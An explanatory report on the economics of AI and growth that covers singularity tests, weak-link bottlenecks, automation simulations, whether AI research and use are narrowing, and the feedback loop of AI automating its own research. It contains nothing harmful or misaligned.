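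In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and capital becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Workers' share of income tends to zero, but they still become very rich, with wages rising by 200% a year in year 80. Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, although this is not one in the mathematical sense because output stays finite on every date.

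### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus then asked whether the American economy showed the signs his model predicts. The table gives the results from the 2017 draft of his paper.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Elasticity near 1, too uncertain to place above or below it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
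| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Capital has fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information makes up more of all capital | Its share is rising slowly | Weakly positive |
| Official figures are hiding rapid progress | No broad acceleration in the industries that use information technology | Negative |

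In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. On the trend since 2000, the United States would reach that share around 2100. Information's share of all capital would take more than a century to reach the required level. In his 2021 article, Nordhaus again concluded that a singularity before 2100 was unlikely.

Newer figures come from *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), a preliminary paper by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They put capital's share of income in American private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that rate, about 0.4 points a year, the share would reach 80% around 2120. They also found that the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though businesses use vastly more computing.

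Jones and Tonetti take the fall in computing's share as a sign that computing is a poor substitute for other inputs. That fits the period since 2000, but in the 1990s computing's share rose even though computing was getting cheaper then too. The data also predate most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

These tests use straight-line projections, which could put the date of a takeoff much too late, because growth in Nordhaus's simulation looks ordinary for decades before it takes off. The tests are good evidence that computing had not set off runaway growth by the 2010s, but weaker evidence about machines that can do work earlier computers could not.

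### Weak links

In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production, one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. The model is named after the rubber seals that failed in cold weather and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Economists now use "weak link" for any task or input that is hard to replace and so limits total output. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

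Suppose software makes up 2% of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is 0.5. If S is the amount of software, R the amount of everything else and Y total output, all starting at 1, then

1/Y = 0.02/S + 0.98/R

If software becomes unlimited, the first term disappears and Y rises to 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so the economy becomes only 2% larger. Just doubling the amount of software brings half of that gain. Computer scientists call the same arithmetic Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

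The general formula in Jones and Tonetti's paper multiplies output by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of the economy that becomes unlimited and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows output afterwards as a multiple of output before.

| Share that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
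| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row to estimate the effect of automating all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of what workers earn, or a third of the economy. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by just under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a 19% gain from replacing half of all inputs, which matches the third row with an elasticity of 0.2. It cites the version of Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which the blog's author helps to edit.

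These gains leave out what displaced workers do next. Suppose everyone in cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there. The labour available for those jobs would double, and with an elasticity of 0.3, total output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The 48% figure is a rough extension of the formula, not a result from the paper. Retraining half the workforce would take many years, so 19% may be closer to the short-run gain and 48% a possible long-run gain. Neither figure includes the effect of new discoveries.

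GDP can also miss some of the benefit. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research might give people decades of extra healthy life, which could matter more to them than a somewhat larger economy.

### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

The formula describes a single jump in which some tasks become unlimited and the rest stay the same. But businesses also automate more tasks over time. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation and used the results to simulate the future.

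No record existed of which tasks people had automated and when, so researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. By this measure, American private business had automated about a third of its tasks in 1950 and 81% by 2023. On average, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

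Most growth came from using these fast-improving machines for more tasks. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving at the same rate, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. This is consistent with the small gains from unlimited software, because improving a machine at a task it already does soon stops helping.

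Jones and Tonetti simulate a loop in which research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting rise in output funds more research. They run it with two sets of assumptions. One extends past trends in private business as a whole, and the other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
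|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of people's remaining tasks automated each year at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person at first | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long-run result | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite income just before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

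Both columns assume an elasticity of 0.3, a workforce that grows by 1% a year and ideas that become much harder to find. They also assume people get better at a given task by 0.5% a year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by judgement.

The date of 2060 is better read as a delay of about 40 years, counted from whenever machines in general start to improve the way computers do. The second simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate, so it describes an economy that has already changed.

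The first future is less steady than it looks. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, which has to exceed 1 for growth to explode. Roughly, it equals

(0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of remaining tasks that businesses automate each year and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With x at 1.7%, the result is 0.98. With x at 1.8%, it is 1.02. Their more exact figure for the first future is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. So the slow growth of the next fifty years comes from a very slow approach to an extraordinary growth rate, and a small error in measuring automation decides whether the model explodes in the end.

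That measurement is the least certain part of the paper. When Jones and Tonetti halved ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, their minimum estimate of machines' lead over people in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The simulation results are also still changing. In version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040 in the faster scenario, but slides Jones presented on 1 May show 13%.

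### What critics dispute

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks. A satellite-guided tractor, for example, counts as a new way of doing an old task, tilling the soil. They explain that in a model of weak links, adding new tasks could reduce output, because each one is another possible bottleneck. Bayesian Investor objects in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that the last tasks have historically been very slow to automate because machines were built for one purpose. A system that can transfer what it learns from one task to another might automate the remaining tasks much faster.

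But the list may also grow if innovation keeps creating new, more complex tasks that people do better than machines, a possibility Nordhaus discusses. He thinks superintelligent machines would eventually automate tasks faster than new ones appeared, but whether anyone can build such machines is the question in dispute.

The elasticity is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti base their value of 0.3 on studies of capital and labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower, because firms in those studies could also respond to prices by automating more tasks. Nordhaus's review put the elasticity between capital and labour near 1. This difference matters because, in the weak-link formula, the gain from any unlimited task grows without limit as the elasticity approaches 1.

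Bayesian Investor has a different objection, that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. This follows from Jones and Tonetti's own model, in which tasks are complements but a machine that can do a given task is a perfect substitute for the person doing it. If machines could do every task, slow-improving labour would no longer limit output. In Nordhaus's aviation example, cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite.

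The dispute is therefore largely about how soon machines can do the last tasks left to people. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some of them for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class or looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 AI will be better than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, energy and other physical inputs would become the weak links.

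Bayesian Investor's main evidence is that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer. That this trend will extend to physical work is mostly a prediction. Jones uses self-driving cars as a warning, because more than twenty years have passed since DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles. Still, if automation moves fast enough, bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion, as Davidson and colleagues also found.

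Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so AI research cannot speed itself up separately from the rest of science. AI might also change how strongly past ideas help new ones, which the model holds constant at its historical value. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them. His most important objection is that research in the model improves every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks.

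### Does research move to the bottleneck?

This objection is consistent with the history of lock-in, in which research kept going to the technology that was already ahead. Lock-in arises between substitutes, such as coal and solar power, whereas the objection concerns bottlenecks, which arise between complements, such as software and house-building. In the 2012 model of clean and dirty technology, research goes to the more advanced technology when the two are substitutes and to the less advanced one when they are complements.

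A simple example illustrates how strong the incentive to improve the slower fields could be. In an economy with two equally important halves and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, a 1% improvement in either half raises total output by 0.5%. If one half then becomes ten times as productive, a further 1% improvement in that half raises output by only 0.09%, while a 1% improvement in the slow half raises it by 0.91%, about ten times as much.

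If inventors receive similar shares of that value in both halves, research should move to the slow half unless progress there costs more than ten times as much. This is an inference from the models of directed research, and neither Nordhaus nor Jones and Tonetti test it.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result for investment. In its model, machines improve as they collect data. When tasks are complements, firms direct more of their capital to the tasks with little data. When tasks are close enough substitutes, capital may concentrate in the tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may stay confined to them. This result is also theoretical, so it describes firms' incentives and is not evidence of how they have invested.

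In the British cotton industry, John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work much faster, and as it spread, spinners could not make enough yarn. Inventors responded with the spinning jenny in the 1760s, followed by the water frame and the spinning mule. Yarn then became plentiful and weavers scarce, and Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785. The economist Nathan Rosenberg used sequences like this to argue that imbalances between connected processes guide inventors' choice of problems. But the process was slow, and power looms did not displace most handloom weavers until well into the 19th century.

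Other bottlenecks have lasted much longer, even though rising prices should have made Baumol's slow industries increasingly attractive to inventors. American construction is an extreme case. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2023) found that its output per worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Leonardo D'Amico and co-authors (2024) attribute much of the stagnation to land-use rules, which keep projects and building companies small. A small builder has little reason to invest in research, because it can use the results on only a few houses.

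Other fields lack buyers. Parents may badly need cheaper childcare but be unable to pay for years of research into it, and many would not want a machine to look after their children at any price. The lack of treatments for tropical diseases shows that too few paying buyers can hold back research even when a treatment would save many lives.

Sometimes a field attracts plenty of money but lacks the scientific knowledge to make progress. The market for a good Alzheimer's treatment was enormous, and many firms were trying to develop one, but Jeffrey Cummings and colleagues (2014) found that 99.6% of the drugs that companies tested against the disease between 2002 and 2012 failed.

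Research spending can help distinguish these causes, though this too is an inference. If companies spend heavily on a bottleneck and get little for it, as with Alzheimer's, the obstacle is probably technical, and better research tools might remove it. If they spend very little despite high prices, as in construction, the cause is more likely to be regulation or market structure, and cheaper research alone may change little. Today's bottlenecks are also a biased sample, because people stop thinking of a problem as a bottleneck once inventors have solved it, as they did with the shortage of yarn. Looking only at the remaining ones makes research seem less responsive to bottlenecks than it has been.

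## Is AI being developed in a narrow direction?

If AI learns to do only some kinds of work, the tasks it cannot do will limit how much the economy gains from it. AI can also be narrow in another sense, when researchers concentrate on a few ways of building it, but that is not evidence that its abilities are narrow. Most large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use one design, the transformer, but people use them for tasks as varied as tax questions and translation.

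### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the computers and software of its time, not because it is better than its rivals. Its main example is the deep neural network, a program that learns from data through many layers of simple connected units. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which adjusts the connections to reduce errors. But training a network requires enormous numbers of multiplications that can be done in parallel, and ordinary processors worked through their instructions in sequence. Several teams built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but most of these suited logic-based AI better, and there were too few buyers to fund the development of chips for neural networks.

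Neural networks need hardware that can do many simple calculations at once, and graphics chips (GPUs) met that need by accident. Their makers had designed them for video games and animation, which require the same kind of calculation, and researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker compares two systems that learned to recognise cats. Google's 2012 system used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

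Gamers had therefore paid for the hardware that neural networks needed. Demand did shape the invention, but it came from buyers who had no interest in AI. The history shows that unsuitable chips can delay a good idea by decades, but not that they can suppress it permanently. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Large training datasets also became available at about the same time as the faster chips, so hardware was not the only obstacle.

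Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chipmakers began designing chips specifically for neural networks. A new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop, so makers concentrated on methods that already had customers. Capsule networks, an alternative way of recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

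Chips still influence which designs researchers try. Nvidia's A100, a graphics chip from 2020, can do about 312 trillion operations a second when multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), but only about 20 trillion in ordinary, more precise arithmetic. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao proposed Mamba, a rival to the transformer. The next year they adapted it to existing chips by making it rely mainly on matrix multiplication. Its core then ran two to eight times as fast, which helped make Mamba more competitive.

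The transformer's dominance has weakened a little since then. In 2025 Nvidia, IBM and the Chinese company Alibaba all released language models that replace many of the transformer's most computation-heavy layers with ones that need less computation, such as Mamba's. Developers also use alternatives to graphics chips. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. But all these chips specialise in multiplying matrices, so having several suppliers does little to widen the choice of methods.

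*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly instead of writing one word at a time. The paper argues this but does not measure it. The two approaches also overlap, since many text-diffusion models are themselves transformers. In 2025 the company Inception released one that it said could produce more than 1,000 words or parts of words a second on standard Nvidia chips.

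### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, identified the AI papers in an online archive of 1.84 million articles and used software to sort their contents into several hundred topics. Two of their three measures of diversity account for how evenly research covers the topics. Both rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning was taking off, and stagnated from 2017. The third measure, which ignores how much research each topic attracts, mostly levelled off earlier. Deep learning seems to have made AI research more varied at first, before diversity stopped increasing.

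AI research involving companies was less varied than other AI research, even in samples of the same size. Companies concentrated on deep learning and its hardware, advertising and recommendation systems, while universities did more work on health and on legal and ethical questions. But MIT, Stanford and Berkeley were also among the organisations with the least varied research, although the estimates for individual organisations were imprecise. This suggests that the pursuit of profit cannot be the whole explanation.

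Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how much the vocabulary of pairs of papers across computer science overlapped in each year from 2015 to 2025. The overlap grew steadily, which they attribute to the field concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. The trend began well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

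Klinger and colleagues found that AI research itself was becoming more varied until 2017. Computer science as a whole can still look narrower if AI's share of it grows. For example, if AI goes from 20% to 50% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 4% to 25%.

Topic counts also give a mixed picture. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that in 2024 large language models became the most common topic at the conferences it examined, and that they accounted for about 1,296 papers in 2025. But researchers now apply language models to medicine, law and robotics, so counting them as one topic exaggerates the narrowing. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares 2022–24 with 2019–21 and finds that seven of the ten fastest-growing topics were in computer vision, such as three-dimensional scenes and video.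 The five topics that declined most were all in general machine learning, including the theory of fairness. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) suggests that deep learning is overshadowing other kinds of AI research. Researchers have clearly converged on one family of methods, but it is much less clear that they are working on a smaller range of problems.

### Do customers steer AI towards programming?

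Programming is one of the largest uses of AI, though its share varies greatly between products. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that programming accounted for 36% of conversations with its assistant, Claude. Aaron Chatterji and co-authors (2025) found that 4.2% of messages to ChatGPT were about programming, but they studied only consumer accounts.

Programming matters more for revenue. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent $4.0 billion on AI programming tools in 2025. That was 55% of what they spent on AI products for particular departments, and about 11% of their total spending on generative AI. In February 2026 Anthropic said its programming tool, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Anthropic's other revenue includes sales to businesses that use its models in their own programming products,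 so programming's true share was higher.

Developers rarely publish how they divide their training effort, but in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model. One stage used about 600,000 examples of reasoning, mostly in mathematics and programming, and about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and answering factual questions.

Customers' spending is one possible reason for this emphasis. Another is that a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Marking the attempts is quick if a computer can do it, for example by running a program to see whether it works, whereas an expert may need an hour to judge a piece of legal advice.

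Comparisons between fields provide some evidence about both explanations. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. In July 2025 it reported that this length was doubling every two to six months in programming, mathematics and science questions. Tasks that involved operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, but their length was growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driving software was improving much more slowly, although the market for self-driving cars is potentially enormous.

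Contest mathematics has few paying customers, but its answers are relatively easy to check. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. This suggests that fast progress does not require many customers. But developers had other reasons to want good results, such as publicity and the hope that mathematical training would improve reasoning in general.

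Professional documents are harder to check, but employers pay a lot for them. In OpenAI's GDPval test (2025), experts compare AI's work with that of professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. They judged the work of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at least as good as the professional's in about 12% of comparisons. OpenAI reported about 39% for GPT-5 in 2025 and 71% for GPT-5.2 at the end of that year. So fast progress does not require automatic marking either, although OpenAI tested its own models and chose tasks with clear instructions.

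These measurements cannot show how much each cause contributes. Programming has both paying customers and answers that a computer can check, and customers may pay partly because they can check the results. People who design tests also prefer tasks that are easy to mark, so the comparisons leave out many fields where AI may be progressing slowly. A better test would need a sudden change in what customers would pay for one kind of AI work, with no change in how easy that work is to check. The American vaccine policies were a similar case, since they changed demand without changing the science.

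Usage figures can also make AI's abilities look narrower than they are. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model a worker who has to spend time supervising an AI tool. Suppose an hour of a lawyer's own work is worth $100 to her firm, and an hour spent supervising AI produces work worth $98, so she does not use the tool. If the tool improves by 4%, the supervised hour produces work worth about $102, and she does. Many programmers and few lawyers might therefore use AI even if it were only slightly better at programming. The model is theoretical, and it leaves out how customers influence what developers build.

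### Police contracts and facial recognition

Governments can steer AI by supplying data as well as by spending money. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines Chinese facial-recognition companies that worked for the police. Their contracts often gave them access to surveillance video, which they could also use to improve their commercial software.

To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers compared "data-rich" police contracts, where the local authorities had bought more high-resolution surveillance cameras than the median, with "data-scarce" ones, where they had bought fewer. All these companies had won police contracts, so the comparison controls for many of the other benefits a police customer might bring, such as money and a better reputation.

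Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than companies with data-scarce contracts. They also produced more government software, so the police work had not simply taken engineers away from other projects. Before the contracts, the two groups' output had followed similar trends. The other explanations the researchers tested, including better connections with local officials, did not account for the result.

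*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police agencies bought more facial recognition software after local political unrest. Unrest might also be more common in places where the economy is changing quickly, so the researchers checked the result using unrest they could predict from the weather.

They then followed companies that won a police contract in a place where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, some of them for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. The contracts did not seem to harm other AI companies.

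Together the two studies are strong evidence that a government's demand and data can speed up one branch of AI. They cannot show whether this made AI narrower overall, because all the companies they followed were already working on facial recognition. The researchers describe the new products as mostly small inventions. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier version of the first study, includes a model in which a surveillance state's demand for AI can raise growth and still distort the direction of innovation.

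The European Union, by contrast, has banned particular uses of AI. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited companies from building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also bans systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition to identify people in public only in a few situations, such as a search for a missing person. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide sales. The law does not cover systems used only for military purposes or national security.

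It is too early to know much about how these rules affect research. They should matter most to specialised companies, which may lose their main market. A company with a general model can sell it for thousands of other purposes, so losing a few uses gives it little reason to change what it develops. The ban on collecting images of faces could have a larger effect, because it limits the kind of data that helped the Chinese companies.

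### Is AI narrowing the range of science?

AI may also influence the direction of other research. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

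The researchers measured the range of subjects by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were working on similar problems without building on each other's results.

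The availability of data appears to be the main reason for the concentration. Scientists used AI much more to study topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity and funding priority had almost no relation to how much they used it. In this case, technical opportunity seems to matter more than demand.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics, which is very unlikely because fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, though the effect could grow as more scientists adopt AI. Hao and colleagues also say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. For example, ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which would explain some of the extra papers and citations among AI users.

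Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a similar concentration in a larger collection of 227 million works from 46 fields. They separated research that used AI as a method from research that only mentioned it. The papers that used AI covered fewer topics, relied more on conventional statistical methods, and cited more computer science but not more work from other fields.

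Whole disciplines do not show the same narrowing. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the variety of topics in mathematics and physics stayed almost constant from 2015 to 2025. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, largely because more papers included standard statements about licences and authors' contributions. Most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 common phrases of this kind. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) reports that papers' topics became more concentrated between 2010 and 2025, while the work they cited still came from a wide range of subjects.

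The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills the gaps between existing results. In these models, moderately capable AI makes it easier to work on well-understood subjects, so scientists stay close to them. Only highly capable AI encourages them to explore further. Most of Hao and colleagues' data predates large language models, so the narrowing they found may partly reflect the limits of older tools.

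### One model for many fields

A company that wants to sell a better programming assistant usually improves a general language model, which its customers in law or medicine can then use too. With aircraft or drugs, by contrast, work on one product often does little to improve the others.

Test scores also tend to rise together. Yangjun Ruan and co-authors (2024) compared dozens of public language models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores. But a company with more data and computing power can train a model to be better at everything, so scores could rise together even if learning one subject didn't improve a model's performance in the others.

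Experiments that change only part of the training are more informative. They show that abilities do spread from one field to another, but how far depends on the training method. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) found that adding computer code to language models' training text improved the models' reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and their general knowledge by up to 4.2%. Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little in other fields. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

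Tests of unfamiliar problems provide further evidence. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers help little. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024, and at the end of that year a version of its o3 model solved about 76%. In 2026 newer systems made rapid gains on harder versions of the test and on research-level mathematics. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only repeat its training data. They are weaker evidence of progress in every field, because the answers to the puzzles and to many mathematical problems are easy to check.

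Physical work is the largest gap. A language model can explain how to rewire a house, but a robot also has to handle the cables and deal with whatever is behind the wall. The internet contains vast amounts of text and code but very little data about what hands feel and do. Researchers now use transformers in robotics, so the concentration on that design does not exclude robotics, but robot developers still have to collect much of their data separately.

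### Is AI aimed too much at replacing workers?

In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued that companies were putting too much effort into using AI to automate existing tasks and too little into creating new tasks for people. For example, a school could use AI to automate some of its teaching, or it could use AI to work out what each pupil finds difficult and then employ more teachers to help.

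Acemoglu and Restrepo based their concern partly on American history. They estimated that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017 automation reduced it by 0.70% a year, while new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Over thirty years, that gap would reduce the demand for labour by about 10%, before counting the benefits of higher productivity.

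Taxes may encourage automation. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the tax changes of 2017. A company might therefore replace a worker with a slightly less efficient machine to save on tax.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in 2023 that automating one person's skill can create opportunities for someone else. London taxi drivers spent years learning the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which hurt those drivers but let many other people drive for a living. If they are right, it is hard to predict a technology's effect on workers from whether its designers meant to replace them or to help them.

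Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied a tool meant to help customer-support workers by suggesting replies for them to send. The company gave it in stages to a minority of the 5,172 workers studied, and the rest served as a comparison. The tool raised the number of problems a worker resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. Although the tool was meant to help workers, a company with the same number of problems to resolve would need about 13% fewer hours of work. Whether it cuts jobs depends partly on whether better or cheaper support leads customers to ask for more of it.

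Businesses seem to use AI largely for automation. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of businesses' use of Claude through their own software involved handing over whole tasks, compared with about half of conversations on its website and apps. But these figures describe how people use an existing product, while Acemoglu and Restrepo claim that a different mix of research would have served workers better. Testing that claim would require estimating what the neglected research could have produced.

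## Does self-improving AI depend on outside demand, money and permission?

Most companies need customers before they can profit from a better product. A laboratory that uses AI to do AI research can be its own customer, because each improvement helps it make the next one. Weak demand for AI among hospitals, builders or airlines might do little to slow such a laboratory.

AI companies also have good reasons to automate their own research before other people's work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a policy paper from September 2026, notes that this research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that the companies have unmatched data on how they do it. It adds that automating the research would give a company a large advantage over its rivals. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning,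 and people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Inventors tend to develop what customers will pay for, and such a laboratory would be an exception. But it would still have to buy chips and electricity and find a site for the chips.

### The core feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "core feedback loop" for the process in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency has already risen quickly. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of about 700 by 2026.

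As in Jones's 1995 growth model, past discoveries also affect new ones directly. Progress in algorithms accelerates if the two effects together satisfy

a + b × c > 1

Suppose existing algorithms become 1% better. If AI's contribution stays the same, new improvements increase by a%. But better algorithms also make AI systems c% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability increases new improvements by b%. The total increase is therefore (a + bc)%. If a is 0.5, b is 0.4 and c is 1, the total is 0.9%, so algorithms keep improving but at a falling percentage rate. If b is 0.6 instead, the total is 1.1% and the rate rises.

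The condition holds human labour and computing power constant, so it directly tests how independent the laboratory is. If the value is above 1, progress would accelerate even if the laboratory never hired another person or bought another chip. If it is below 1, the laboratory needs more labour and computing power every year to maintain its rate of progress. In either case, it has to keep paying for its existing staff and computing power.

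The total can also change. If AI can write code but cannot judge which experiments are worth running, human judgement becomes the scarce input and b falls.

### Narrow progress and temporary spurts

Broad capabilities, which raise economic output, accelerate along with narrow ones only if better algorithms keep helping them enough. Suppose the total for the narrow loop is 1.2, but each 1% gain in efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows while the algorithms accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if practical fields lack training data, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

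Even the narrow loop may not last, because AI will probably help with some parts of building a model more than others. Suppose training a model takes two processes, and their computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes and A is overall efficiency, then

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose also that AI improves only A2, and that the two processes cost the same at first. The table shows what happens as the second process improves. Its last two columns use illustrative values: a is 0.6, and a 1% gain in overall efficiency brings 2% more improvements to the second process.

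| Efficiency of second process | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of second process | Growth rate of overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.47 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

Progress in the second process speeds up until it is four times as efficient as at the start, but overall progress is already slower than at the start by the time the second process has doubled in efficiency. Overall efficiency can never more than double, because the first process still costs as much as before and limits the laboratory in the same way that weak links limit an economy.

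The size of the spurt depends on how much of the cost AI can reduce. If the second process accounted for 90% of the cost at first, overall efficiency could rise almost tenfold. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run. A new network design is harder to check, because researchers may have to train a large model to find out whether it works.

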